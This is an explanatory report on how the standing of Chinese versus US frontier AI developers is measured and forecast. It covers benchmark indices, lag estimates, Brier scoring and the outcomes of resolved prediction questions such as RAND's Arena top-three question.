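# How accurately forecasters judge the standing of Chinese and US frontier AI developers

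## What does it mean for one country's AI developers to be ahead, and how is a forecast of it scored?

Since about 2023, analysts, forecasters and prediction market users have tried to estimate how far the leading Chinese AI developers are behind the leading American ones, and whether the gap will grow or shrink. Most of these estimates concern frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. Nearly all frontier models are large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and other data and then answer questions, write code and carry out longer tasks on a computer.

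### The developers

Five American companies come up most often. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini through its Google DeepMind laboratory. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released the Llama models and in 2026 switched to a series called Muse. Elon Musk's xAI, which some sources from 2026 call SpaceXAI, makes Grok.

Among the Chinese developers, DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, makes models such as V3 and R1. The e-commerce group Alibaba makes Qwen, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes Seed. Two start-ups, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), make Kimi and GLM respectively. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, notes that nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run the trained parameters, while the American frontier models remain closed.

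A country's standing usually means the standing of its best model, whichever company made it. This can hide how the countries' other developers compare. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, gave Anthropic's best model 60 points, OpenAI's 59, Moonshot's 57 and xAI's 54. The United States was therefore ahead of China, even though Moonshot, a Chinese company, was ahead of xAI, a large American one.

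### Why people forecast it

Export controls are one reason these forecasts matter. US rules restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and the case for them rests partly on the forecast that Chinese developers with fewer chips will catch up more slowly than they otherwise would. Someone who expects Chinese companies to catch up anyway will see less point in the controls, or will want much stricter ones.

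The other reason dates from September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay in favour of developing the most capable systems more slowly. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI who studies Chinese AI, quotes its central condition, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, above all China. On that view, if officials think the lead is twelve months when it is really six, they may slow down by more than it allows. The opposite mistake leads them to refuse a slowdown that the lead would allow.

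Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. Several of them wanted stricter export controls so that the United States would feel comfortable slowing down later. Qian complains that such conversations mix model capability with other things, such as China's electricity supply or its pool of engineers, and that "ahead" then means whatever the speaker is most worried about.

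### Four meanings of "ahead"

The most common comparison is the capability gap, the difference between the scores of the best American and the best Chinese model on the same date.

Lag expresses the same distance as the time between the first US model reaching a level of capability and the first Chinese model reaching it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by Epoch AI's measure no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024, a lag of 14 months. To track the lag daily, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's score on each date and counts back to the last time the leading US model scored the same or worse, treating scores within one point as equal.

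The gap in points and the lag in months need not change together, because the frontier does not advance at a constant speed. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). The trend for models without that ability was about 6 points a year. A gap of 7 points therefore equals about 14 months of progress at the slower rate and six months at the faster one. A forecaster who expects the gap to "stay the same" has to specify whether they mean in points or in months.

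Developers can also be compared on cost, meaning what they pay to reach a given capability. The figure usually quoted is the final-run cost, which covers only the training run that produced the model and excludes research, failed runs, staff and hardware purchases. The price customers pay is a separate measure, and it varies widely even between American companies. In the July 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and cost $1.04 per test task, against $2.75 for Claude Fable 5.

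Finally, a developer can be ahead in computing power, the stock of chips it can use for experiments, training and serving customers. This is broader than training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. It also differs from electricity supply. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that advanced chips and memory are the binding constraint and that extra electricity cannot replace them.

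Suppose that on 1 June an American developer, A, has a best model that scores 160, and a Chinese developer, B, releases one that scores 155. A first reached 155 on 1 January, with a model whose final training run cost $100 million. The final run for B's model cost $25 million. A owns 500,000 chips and B owns 50,000 of the same type. A journalist could accurately report that B is behind by five points, by five months or by a factor of ten in chips, or that B reached 155 with a final run that cost a quarter as much as A's.

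B's lower cost in this example does not show that B would overtake A if both had the same number of chips. Training methods improve, so A could probably also have reached 155 more cheaply in June than in January. B may have cut its cost further by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. B could do this because A reached 155 first.

### How the capability measures work

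A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish between them. Tracking the frontier for longer requires a measure that remains useful after its component tests saturate, and forecasters mostly use three such measures.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview* in mid-2026. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles item response theory, a technique for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the core equation:

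expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which governs how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On the ARC-AGI puzzles (slope 0.21), a rise from 140 to 150 on the index lifts the expected score from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, a benchmark of equal difficulty with a slope of 0.08, the same rise lifts it only from 39% to 59%. A computer fits all the values of C, D and α together from the table of results, with no information about who made a model or when. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and publishes a 90% interval around each of the other scores. A model needs at least four usable benchmark results to get a score. Epoch AI's table of scores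 to August 2026 contains no ByteDance model, so in country comparisons "the best Chinese model" means the best one on the list. There is also some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, Epoch AI acknowledges, the index may understate the gap between their models and closed ones.

Arena, which dropped the name LMArena in January 2026, rates models by human preference. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. Votes cast with the names visible do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a relative of the Elo system in chess. The chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings. It follows the same S-shaped curve as in ECI, with the opponent's strength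 replacing a benchmark's difficulty. Arena can add terms to the equation to remove the influence of an answer's style. It made other corrections in May 2026, when it began counting votes from a new source and found that voters there favoured the answer on the left, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Developers may test unreleased models on the site under codenames. Critics have objected that a company can try many variants in private and publish the most popular one; Arena replied that any non-trivial gain in score has to come from a substantially better model.

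A composite index is simpler. Someone chooses a set of tests and takes a weighted average of the scores. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In a snapshot by Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model profiles, the French model Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four categories, which average to its total of 26.0. The tests are mainly text and in English. The tests and weights also change, so scores from different versions can't be compared. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0, VentureBeat reported, the top models went from 73 points to 50 or below without having become any worse.

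### How a forecast question works

A probability forecast assigns a probability to an event, such as a 20% chance that a Chinese model will have the highest Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score on 31 December 2027. To be scored, the forecast needs a question with resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the answer is yes or no. A typical example is *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. It resolves to the highest score that Epoch AI has reported as of 31 December 2026. If Epoch AI revises its method, the most recent official scores count, and if the meaning of the scores changes, the person who resolves the question may adjust them.

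Such clauses matter because Epoch AI fits all its scores jointly, so new results can change an old model's score. In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.03. In the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, they scored 153.06 and 153.31. A question about which model was better at the end of 2025 would therefore have resolved to Gemini 3 Pro at the time, but to GPT-5.2 nine months later.

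Rankings raise a similar problem. Arena publishes a raw rank for each model and also a rank spread, the best and worst places the model could hold given statistical uncertainty. Whether a model with a raw rank of 4 and a spread of 2 to 6 is "in the top three" depends on which column the question's author meant. Comparing countries also requires assigning each company to one, and the right choice is not always obvious. Epoch AI, for example, lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

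### The Brier score and calibration

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. For N questions it is the average:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to a Chinese model leading on a certain date. If none does, the score is 0.2² = 0.04; if one does, it is 0.8² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50% gets 0.25 in either case. The square has a useful effect. If a forecaster truly believes that the chance is q, the score that they should expect from stating p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and this is lowest when p equals q. Exaggeration and excessive caution both cost points on average, so honesty is the best policy.

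Some platforms use a version that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. On a yes-or-no question this counts the same error twice, once for "yes" and once for "no", so the scale runs from 0 to 2 and the 0.04 above becomes 0.08. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale and 0.5 on the 0-to-2 scale, so scores from different platforms are directly comparable only if the platforms use the same version.

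A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single resolved question reveals little about it. If an event given a 10% probability happens, the forecaster may have been careless, or may be perfectly calibrated and have met the one case in ten. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent forecasts of 10% has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of those events happen. Telling a true rate of 10% from one of 20% with any confidence takes roughly a hundred questions. Questions about Chinese and American developers require even more, because they are not independent. One surprisingly good Chinese model can count against a dozen forecasts in the same week. A single question still yields a Brier score, and if the event happens, a forecaster who said 1% deserves more blame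 than one who said 30%, but one question cannot show whether a forecaster's probabilities are generally too high or too low.

### Forecasts and estimates of the present

Many well-known claims about China's standing, such as "China is two years behind", are estimates of the present gap rather than forecasts. Such an estimate can be wrong when it is made, because developers hold models back before release, the available measures differ, and even published scores can be revised. Epoch AI scored DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from December 2025, at 144.60 in its data for that month and at 146.47 in a later table. The difference equals about a month and a half of progress at the frontier's recent speed.

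An error about the present carries over into the forecast. Suppose the lag is six months, but an analyst believes it is twelve and expects it to shrink by two over the next year. If it does shrink by two, the analyst will have forecast ten months when the true lag is four, despite being exactly right about the trend. Errors can also cancel. A second analyst who also believes the lag is twelve months, but expects it to shrink by eight, will correctly forecast four despite being wrong about both the starting point and the trend. To find out what either analyst got wrong, a reader needs to know how long they thought the lag was when they made the forecast, and many published forecasts leave that out.

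## How far behind have Chinese models been, and why do the measures disagree?

Most estimates of the lag from 2025 and 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. In 2026, the percentage gap ranged from under 3% to 28%, depending on the test. Public impressions have swung even more. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released its model Kimi K3. Six days later, British and American government testers reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations had consistently shown Chinese models behind over the previous year, while people kept describing China as catching up.

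### Estimates in months

Epoch AI has the longest record. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the frontier of its index was American, and the best Chinese model was seven months behind on average. The lag ranged from four months to 14 months, with the longest following the release of GPT-4. In a later comparison, Epoch AI found that open-weight models have been four months and 8 points behind the closed frontier on average since January 2026. This only approximates a comparison of China with the United States, because Alibaba offers some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only as an online service.

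The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models for the government. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance and cost. In November it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models. On 1 May 2026 it gave its first prominent estimate of the gap as a number of months, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026).

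CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on servers it rented and tested it on nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It weighted the five domains equally and combined the results much as Epoch AI does for its index, but without a separate slope for each test. On this scale DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4.

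CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that the model, released on 16 June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. At hacking, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. CAISI did not convert these comparisons into a lag, but the release dates imply about six months overall and a little over four for hacking.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published an estimate that covers only hacking. It puts open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

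Estimates from the autumn of 2026 are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. In September Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated three to six months for open-weight models, and Epoch AI found six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The Mozilla and Epoch AI figures come second-hand from a late November article in Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article also forecasts that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightens chip rules and companies guard against distillation.

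### From a score to a number of months

Estimates that use the same index can differ by several months, because a score gap can be converted into time in more than one way. In Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, the gap averaged four months and 8 points. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take nearly seven months. Epoch AI likens 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

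Two models from a single edition of Epoch AI's table, the one with data to December 2025, show how this happens. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December, scored 152.03. Alibaba released Qwen3-Max on 24 September, and it scored 145.28. The simplest conversion divides the gap by the yearly trend:

(152.03 − 145.28) / 14 × 12 ≈ 5.8 months

Another way to measure the lag is to find the first American model at Qwen3-Max's level. This was OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.76 and came out on 16 April 2025. Alibaba matched that score to within a point and a half 5.3 months later. But on 11 December, when o3 was almost eight months old, no Chinese company had yet passed it. So the lag was 5.8, 5.3 or 7.9 months, depending on the measure. The 5.3 is the time China took to reach a given level, and the 7.9 is the age, on 11 December, of the first American model at the level of China's best.

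The size of the gap also depends on which models are compared. The best American model in that edition was Google's Gemini 3 Pro rather than GPT-5.2. It scored 153.99, which is 8.7 points above Qwen3-Max, or seven and a half months at the trend's speed. An open-weight Qwen3 model from July 2025 scored 145.26, only 0.02 points below Qwen3-Max. If the two Qwen models are treated as equal, Alibaba reached that level in July, 3.3 months after o3. Models from Moonshot and DeepSeek were within a point of both. Epoch AI adds that no Chinese model had surpassed o3, so the best Chinese score cannot have been above 146.76.

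All of these figures are less precise than they look. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for GPT-5.2 (148.77 to 157.16) and Qwen3-Max (139.81 to 153.20) overlap. If the errors are independent, the gap is between roughly −2 and 14 points, so Qwen3-Max could have been slightly ahead or a year behind. Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost the same as Qwen3-Max, at 145.05, but its interval is much narrower (142.80 to 146.99). Using it in place of Qwen3-Max gives a gap of about 3 to 13 points, so the American model was clearly ahead.

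Later revisions to the index affected this pair too. In the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, Qwen3-Max's score had fallen to 143.82 and the gap between the two models had grown from 6.75 to 9.5 points, an increase equivalent to more than two months.

### Above, below or on the line

A Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to measure the lag despite this. An analyst can date the lag from the American frontier model with the next higher score, which makes the lag look short, or from the one with the next lower score, which makes it look long. The analyst can also fit smooth lines to the scores and compare those. The table applies all three approaches to Chinese models that set a national record on the day they came out, using the September 2026 scores. The last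 column uses Epoch AI's trend line for the American frontier.

| Chinese model | Released | Score | Months after the US record above it | Months after the US record below it | Months behind the US trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
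| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

DeepSeek-R1 is the hardest case to measure. OpenAI had raised the record from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 142.7 with o1 in December, and R1 scored between the two. Its lag is five weeks if counted from the release of o1, or more than four months if counted from o1-mini. The longer figure is consistent with Epoch AI's published minimum of four months. People who remember R1 as nearly level with US models and people who remember it as four months behind may be relying on the same data.

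scaling01 prefers the fitted lines, since they don't favour either side and also reveal whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The drawback is that the answer depends on the type of line and that a line smooths over real breaks in the trend. Kimi K3 could suffer from this, because a line through all the Chinese models would treat much of its jump as noise.

In all three columns the lag is shorter for Kimi K3 than for DeepSeek-V3.2, which is decent evidence that China gained ground in the first half of 2026. But every row gives the lag on a release day, when it is shortest. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's table was still Qwen3.7-Max. The first American model to beat its score, GPT-5.2 Pro, had come out 7.1 months earlier. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the lag dropped to 4.4 months. By 1 September, with no better Chinese model in the table, it had risen to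 5.9 months.

An American release can widen the gap in points without changing the lag in months. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, the gap grew from 7.6 to 10.7 points. The lag stayed the same because the release did not change the date when an American company first passed China's best model.

Part of the difference between CAISI's eight months and lower estimates comes from the choice of Chinese model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2 on Epoch AI's index, just below GPT-5, which put it about eight and a half months behind when it came out in April 2026, close to CAISI's estimate. But Epoch AI gives a higher score to Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier and which was only five months behind the first American model to beat it. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, which leaves open whether a better one existed.

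### Why percentages mislead

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 put the lead of the best American model at 2.7% on Arena, the leaderboard of users' votes, as of March 2026. If the leader had a rating of 1,500, that would be a gap of about 40 points, meaning that voters who pick a winner choose the American model about 56% of the time. How many months this small advantage represents depends on how fast ratings rise. If the top rating rises by ten points a month, 40 points is a lead of four months, and if it rises by three points a month, the lead is more than a year.

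The zero point of Arena's ratings is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale, and the percentage depends on it. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, no model's chance of winning a vote would change, but the 2.7% gap would become 1.6%. Epoch AI's index also has an arbitrary zero point. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was 5% below Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best model, on the Artificial Analysis index. The difference between them on Epoch AI's index was 3.2%.

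Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of Bloomberg, expresses the gap between Chinese and US models as a percentage. The gap fell to 6% in June 2026 from 9% in May, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The analysts pointed to GLM-5.2, which had reached first place in a ranking of agentic coding (programming in which the model carries out many steps by itself). CAISI placed the same model level with an American one from six months earlier, which is compatible with a 6% gap because a lag in time is a different measure.

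The percentage gap between two models can vary widely from test to test, even when the score has a true zero, such as the share of tasks solved. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 answered 90% of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, and GPT-5.5 answered 96%, so DeepSeek's score was 6% lower. In PortBench, where models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, so DeepSeek's score was 44% lower. Any average of such tests will depend mostly on how many of them are nearly saturated. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one, which is 28% lower.

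### What the tests reward

Results in DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, models about two months older. CAISI estimated that V4 was eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly, and two of the benchmarks were held-out tests whose tasks are not public.

DeepSeek may have trained its model for the public benchmarks, and CAISI's software tests offer a rough check. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% and DeepSeek V4 74%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, the scores were 60% and 44%. Claude's odds of success were 1.3 times DeepSeek's on the public test and 1.9 times on the private one, using odds to correct for crowding near the top of the scale. The wider gap on the private test fits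 the suspicion that DeepSeek trained for public benchmarks but doesn't prove it. The two tests demand somewhat different skills, and DeepSeek V4 may be worse at the kind of work in PortBench. DeepSeek may also have reported the benchmarks on which its model happened to do well, without having trained for any of them.

Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 on coding, which would put it at most two months behind, but CAISI measured it as significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Small details of a test can also change the results. CAISI ran the mathematics benchmarks with a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to format its answer, and without that prompt the scores were 5% to 10% lower. That difference is as large as the whole gap between Chinese and US models in some of the percentages above.

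Arena has a different weakness. Many of its voters can't check whether a long piece of work is correct, so they will prefer an answer for its look or tone. Even with a correction for style, most people don't ask questions that only the best models can answer. Kimi K3's best result came in Arena's test of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites, where it beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as Axios reported. Appearance is a large part of that work, so the result may be entirely fair, but it is a poor guide to other tasks.

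The hacking tests of the same month were of the opposite kind. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes asked Kimi K3 to turn each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser into a working attack. It never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running code of the attacker's choice. The most capable American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, though, and it did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests.

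The institutes call these results preliminary, and they base their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on the browser test alone. They also switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models to measure their full capabilities, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier at hacking than overall, so hacking is not always where Chinese models are furthest behind.

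### Kimi K3, third and ninth

In the week of its release, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the leader. According to Artificial Analysis, four of the ten highest-scoring models had come out since 8 July, and the number of companies with a model scoring at least 51 points had risen from two to six in six weeks. By the start of September, Kimi K3 ranked ninth on a different index, Epoch AI's.

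Little of Kimi K3's fall from third to ninth in under seven weeks was a real decline. The two ranks come from different indices. On the September scores, Kimi K3 would have been eighth on Epoch AI's index on the day it came out, and the only model to overtake it afterwards was Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July. Epoch AI also lists several versions of a company's models separately. Of the eight models above Kimi K3, five were OpenAI's and three were Anthropic's, so in a ranking of companies Moonshot was still third, though only 0.2 points ahead of Google. Kimi K3's rank also means very little because sixteen other models had scores inside its 90% interval, which ran from 154.74 to 159.70.

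Some observers doubted the first impression from the start. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and that it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. He noted that developers had tested it at maximum effort, which typically used far more text per answer than similar tests of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. He added that each month of lag now represented more progress than before. Epoch AI's September scores put the lag at release at 4.4 to 5.3 months, near the lower end of his range.

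The decline in the following months was probably more serious. In late November, according to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI, Google and Meta were also ahead of it. The leading Chinese model had gone from three points behind in July to 18 behind.

Part of that change comes from revisions that Artificial Analysis made to the index in the meantime. In July, GLM-5.2 scored 51, nine points below the leader, Claude Fable 5. In version 4.3 of the index, which Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2* uses, the same model scored 39, twelve points below Claude Opus 5. Epoch AI rates Claude Opus 5 about as highly as Claude Fable 5, so the new version seems to have added about three points to the gap without any change in the models. Artificial Analysis revised the index at least once more before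 the end of November, and Tom's Hardware mentions that Chinese models did worse on some of the added tests, including one that tracks how often a model makes things up. But the newer American models were also much better, so the revisions probably don't account for most of the 15 extra points. Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests a return to the usual lag after an unusually good July for Chinese models.

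### Models that the public has not seen

Nearly all of these measurements date a model from its public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often withhold their most capable models for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. Based on personal judgement, the author would add two months to Epoch AI's average of seven. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, had less to gain from making this point, but he has also said that comparisons of released models leave out the ones American companies have not released.

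Epoch AI's own table gives some support for this. It lists two dates for o3: 20 December 2024, when OpenAI first presented the model, and 16 April 2025, when customers could use it. Counting from the presentation puts Qwen3-Max nine months behind o3 instead of 5.3. The o3 that customers got in April may not have been identical to the one from December, so nine months is an upper limit for this pair. A table can also omit a strong model. CAISI's July report includes Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that scored 80% on PortBench, against 61% for Claude Opus 4.8. Epoch AI's September table has no score for Mythos Preview.

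If American companies always held their models back for two months, a forecaster could add two months to every estimate and the trend would be unaffected. But if the delay changes, it distorts the trend. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in September and releases it at once. The lag between releases is six months, but the lag between finished models is eight. If the American company had run safety tests until June before releasing its model, the lag between releases would have been three months, and many people would have concluded that China was catching up fast. The lag between finished models would still have been eight months.

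## How accurate were forecasts with a fixed question and an end date?

Only about a dozen forecasts on the standing of Chinese developers have had a written question, a stated probability and an outcome that anyone can check. Most concern Arena's leaderboard. The crowds that answered were reasonably accurate on average, and their largest error was to underestimate China.

### A Chinese model in Arena's top three

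On 7 October 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, asked users of its forecasting platform whether a Chinese organisation's language model would reach the top three on the Arena leaderboard within twelve months. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model* (2024) required a 1, 2 or 3 in the "Rank" column in the "Overall" category. An organisation counted as Chinese if it was headquartered in mainland China, did most of its language-model work there, or was at least half under mainland Chinese ownership or control. RAND named Alibaba, 01.AI and Zhipu as examples but did not name DeepSeek, which fell under "others".

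The forecasters thought a yes was unlikely. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024) shows a consensus of about 27% at the end of October and 24% on 23 November. It also shows one forecaster at 4%. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Three days later it ranked third on Arena, and the question resolved yes. By then 88 people had made 231 forecasts, and the final consensus was 30%, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative.

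The Brier score for that final consensus is

(0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

which is almost twice the score for answering 50%. The November consensus of 24% scores 0.58, and the forecaster at 4% scores 0.92.

The crowd may have misjudged the speed of events by more than these scores show. Each forecast covered the twelve months from the day it was made. If the chance was spread evenly over the year, the 27% forecast from 31 October implies about a 7% chance in the first twelve weeks, and R1 reached third place exactly twelve weeks later. The Brier score does not reflect this, because a yes in the first month scores the same as a yes in the twelfth.

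The final 30% is also hard to interpret because forecasts on the platform expire after about a month. The consensus could therefore mix forecasts from late December with forecasts from people who had already tried R1.

Bettors who had to predict which company would be in first place did better that month. Mousterou (2025) recorded the 3 January odds on Polymarket, a betting market, for which company would have Arena's top model on 31 January. The odds were 83% for Google's Gemini, 13% for ChatGPT and 2% for "Other", which included DeepSeek, Alibaba and 01.AI. Mousterou thought the market was biased towards the established American companies. The rise of DeepSeek's R1 to third place supports that view, but a bet on a Chinese company would still have lost.

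### What Metaculus meant by "frontier"

Forecasters on Metaculus, where people compete for points, look far more accurate. On 30 May 2023, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked them, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* The community of 136 forecasters put the probability at 83%, and the question resolved yes on 28 May 2024, for a Brier score of 0.03.

Metaculus's questions about "frontier labs" set a much lower bar than RAND's, though. They used training compute to decide which labs qualified. According to Manifold's copy of one question, the frontier labs in April 2023 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, and tenfold growth in training compute would add Meta, Amazon, Hugging Face and the Russian company Yandex.

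In a companion question, *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023), Metaculus asked when a Chinese lab would train a model with at least 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. It opened on the same day as the frontier-lab question, and Metaculus resolved both with the same date, so "frontier lab" almost certainly meant a lab that had trained a model with at least that much compute. The median forecast among 14 people was 3 July 2024, five weeks too late.

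A Chinese company could therefore qualify in May 2024, over a year after GPT-4 came out, with a training run a tenth the size of GPT-4's. That outcome is consistent with a Chinese industry well behind the frontier, and the same forecaster could sensibly have given both 83% on Metaculus and 30% on RAND's platform.

Two related questions seem to have set the bar too low to be informative. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (Wildeford, 2023) resolved yes after four months, with 43 forecasters at 85%. The question about China stayed open for another eight months, so the lab was presumably in another country. *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (Metaculus, 2024) opened on 11 January 2024, with almost three years to run, and resolved yes after five weeks, with 37 forecasters at 81%. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index for another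 three months, so "frontier" here also included models below the best.

Metaculus publishes its own scores for these forecasts, and they need some care. Its baseline score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. An answer of 50% earns 0 and certainty earns 100. A steady 81% on the frontier-model question should have earned about 70, but Metaculus shows a score of 2.0. Metaculus spreads the points over a question's planned life, and this question lasted 35 days out of 1,085, which brings 70 down to about 2. The same arithmetic turns the 83% on the frontier-lab question into about 28, close to the 25.5 that Metaculus reports. Both forecasts were good ones whose low scores come from an early yes.

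### Who would be first

After R1, forecasters faced questions with a higher bar. On 12 March 2025, Metaculus ran three one-day questions about Arena's standings at the end of the month. Each had 32 forecasters and allowed automated forecasters. Metaculus' *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all Anthropic* (2025) had a community forecast of 65% and resolved yes. The forecasts were 26.1% for the matching question about OpenAI and 25% for the one about Google, and both questions resolved no.

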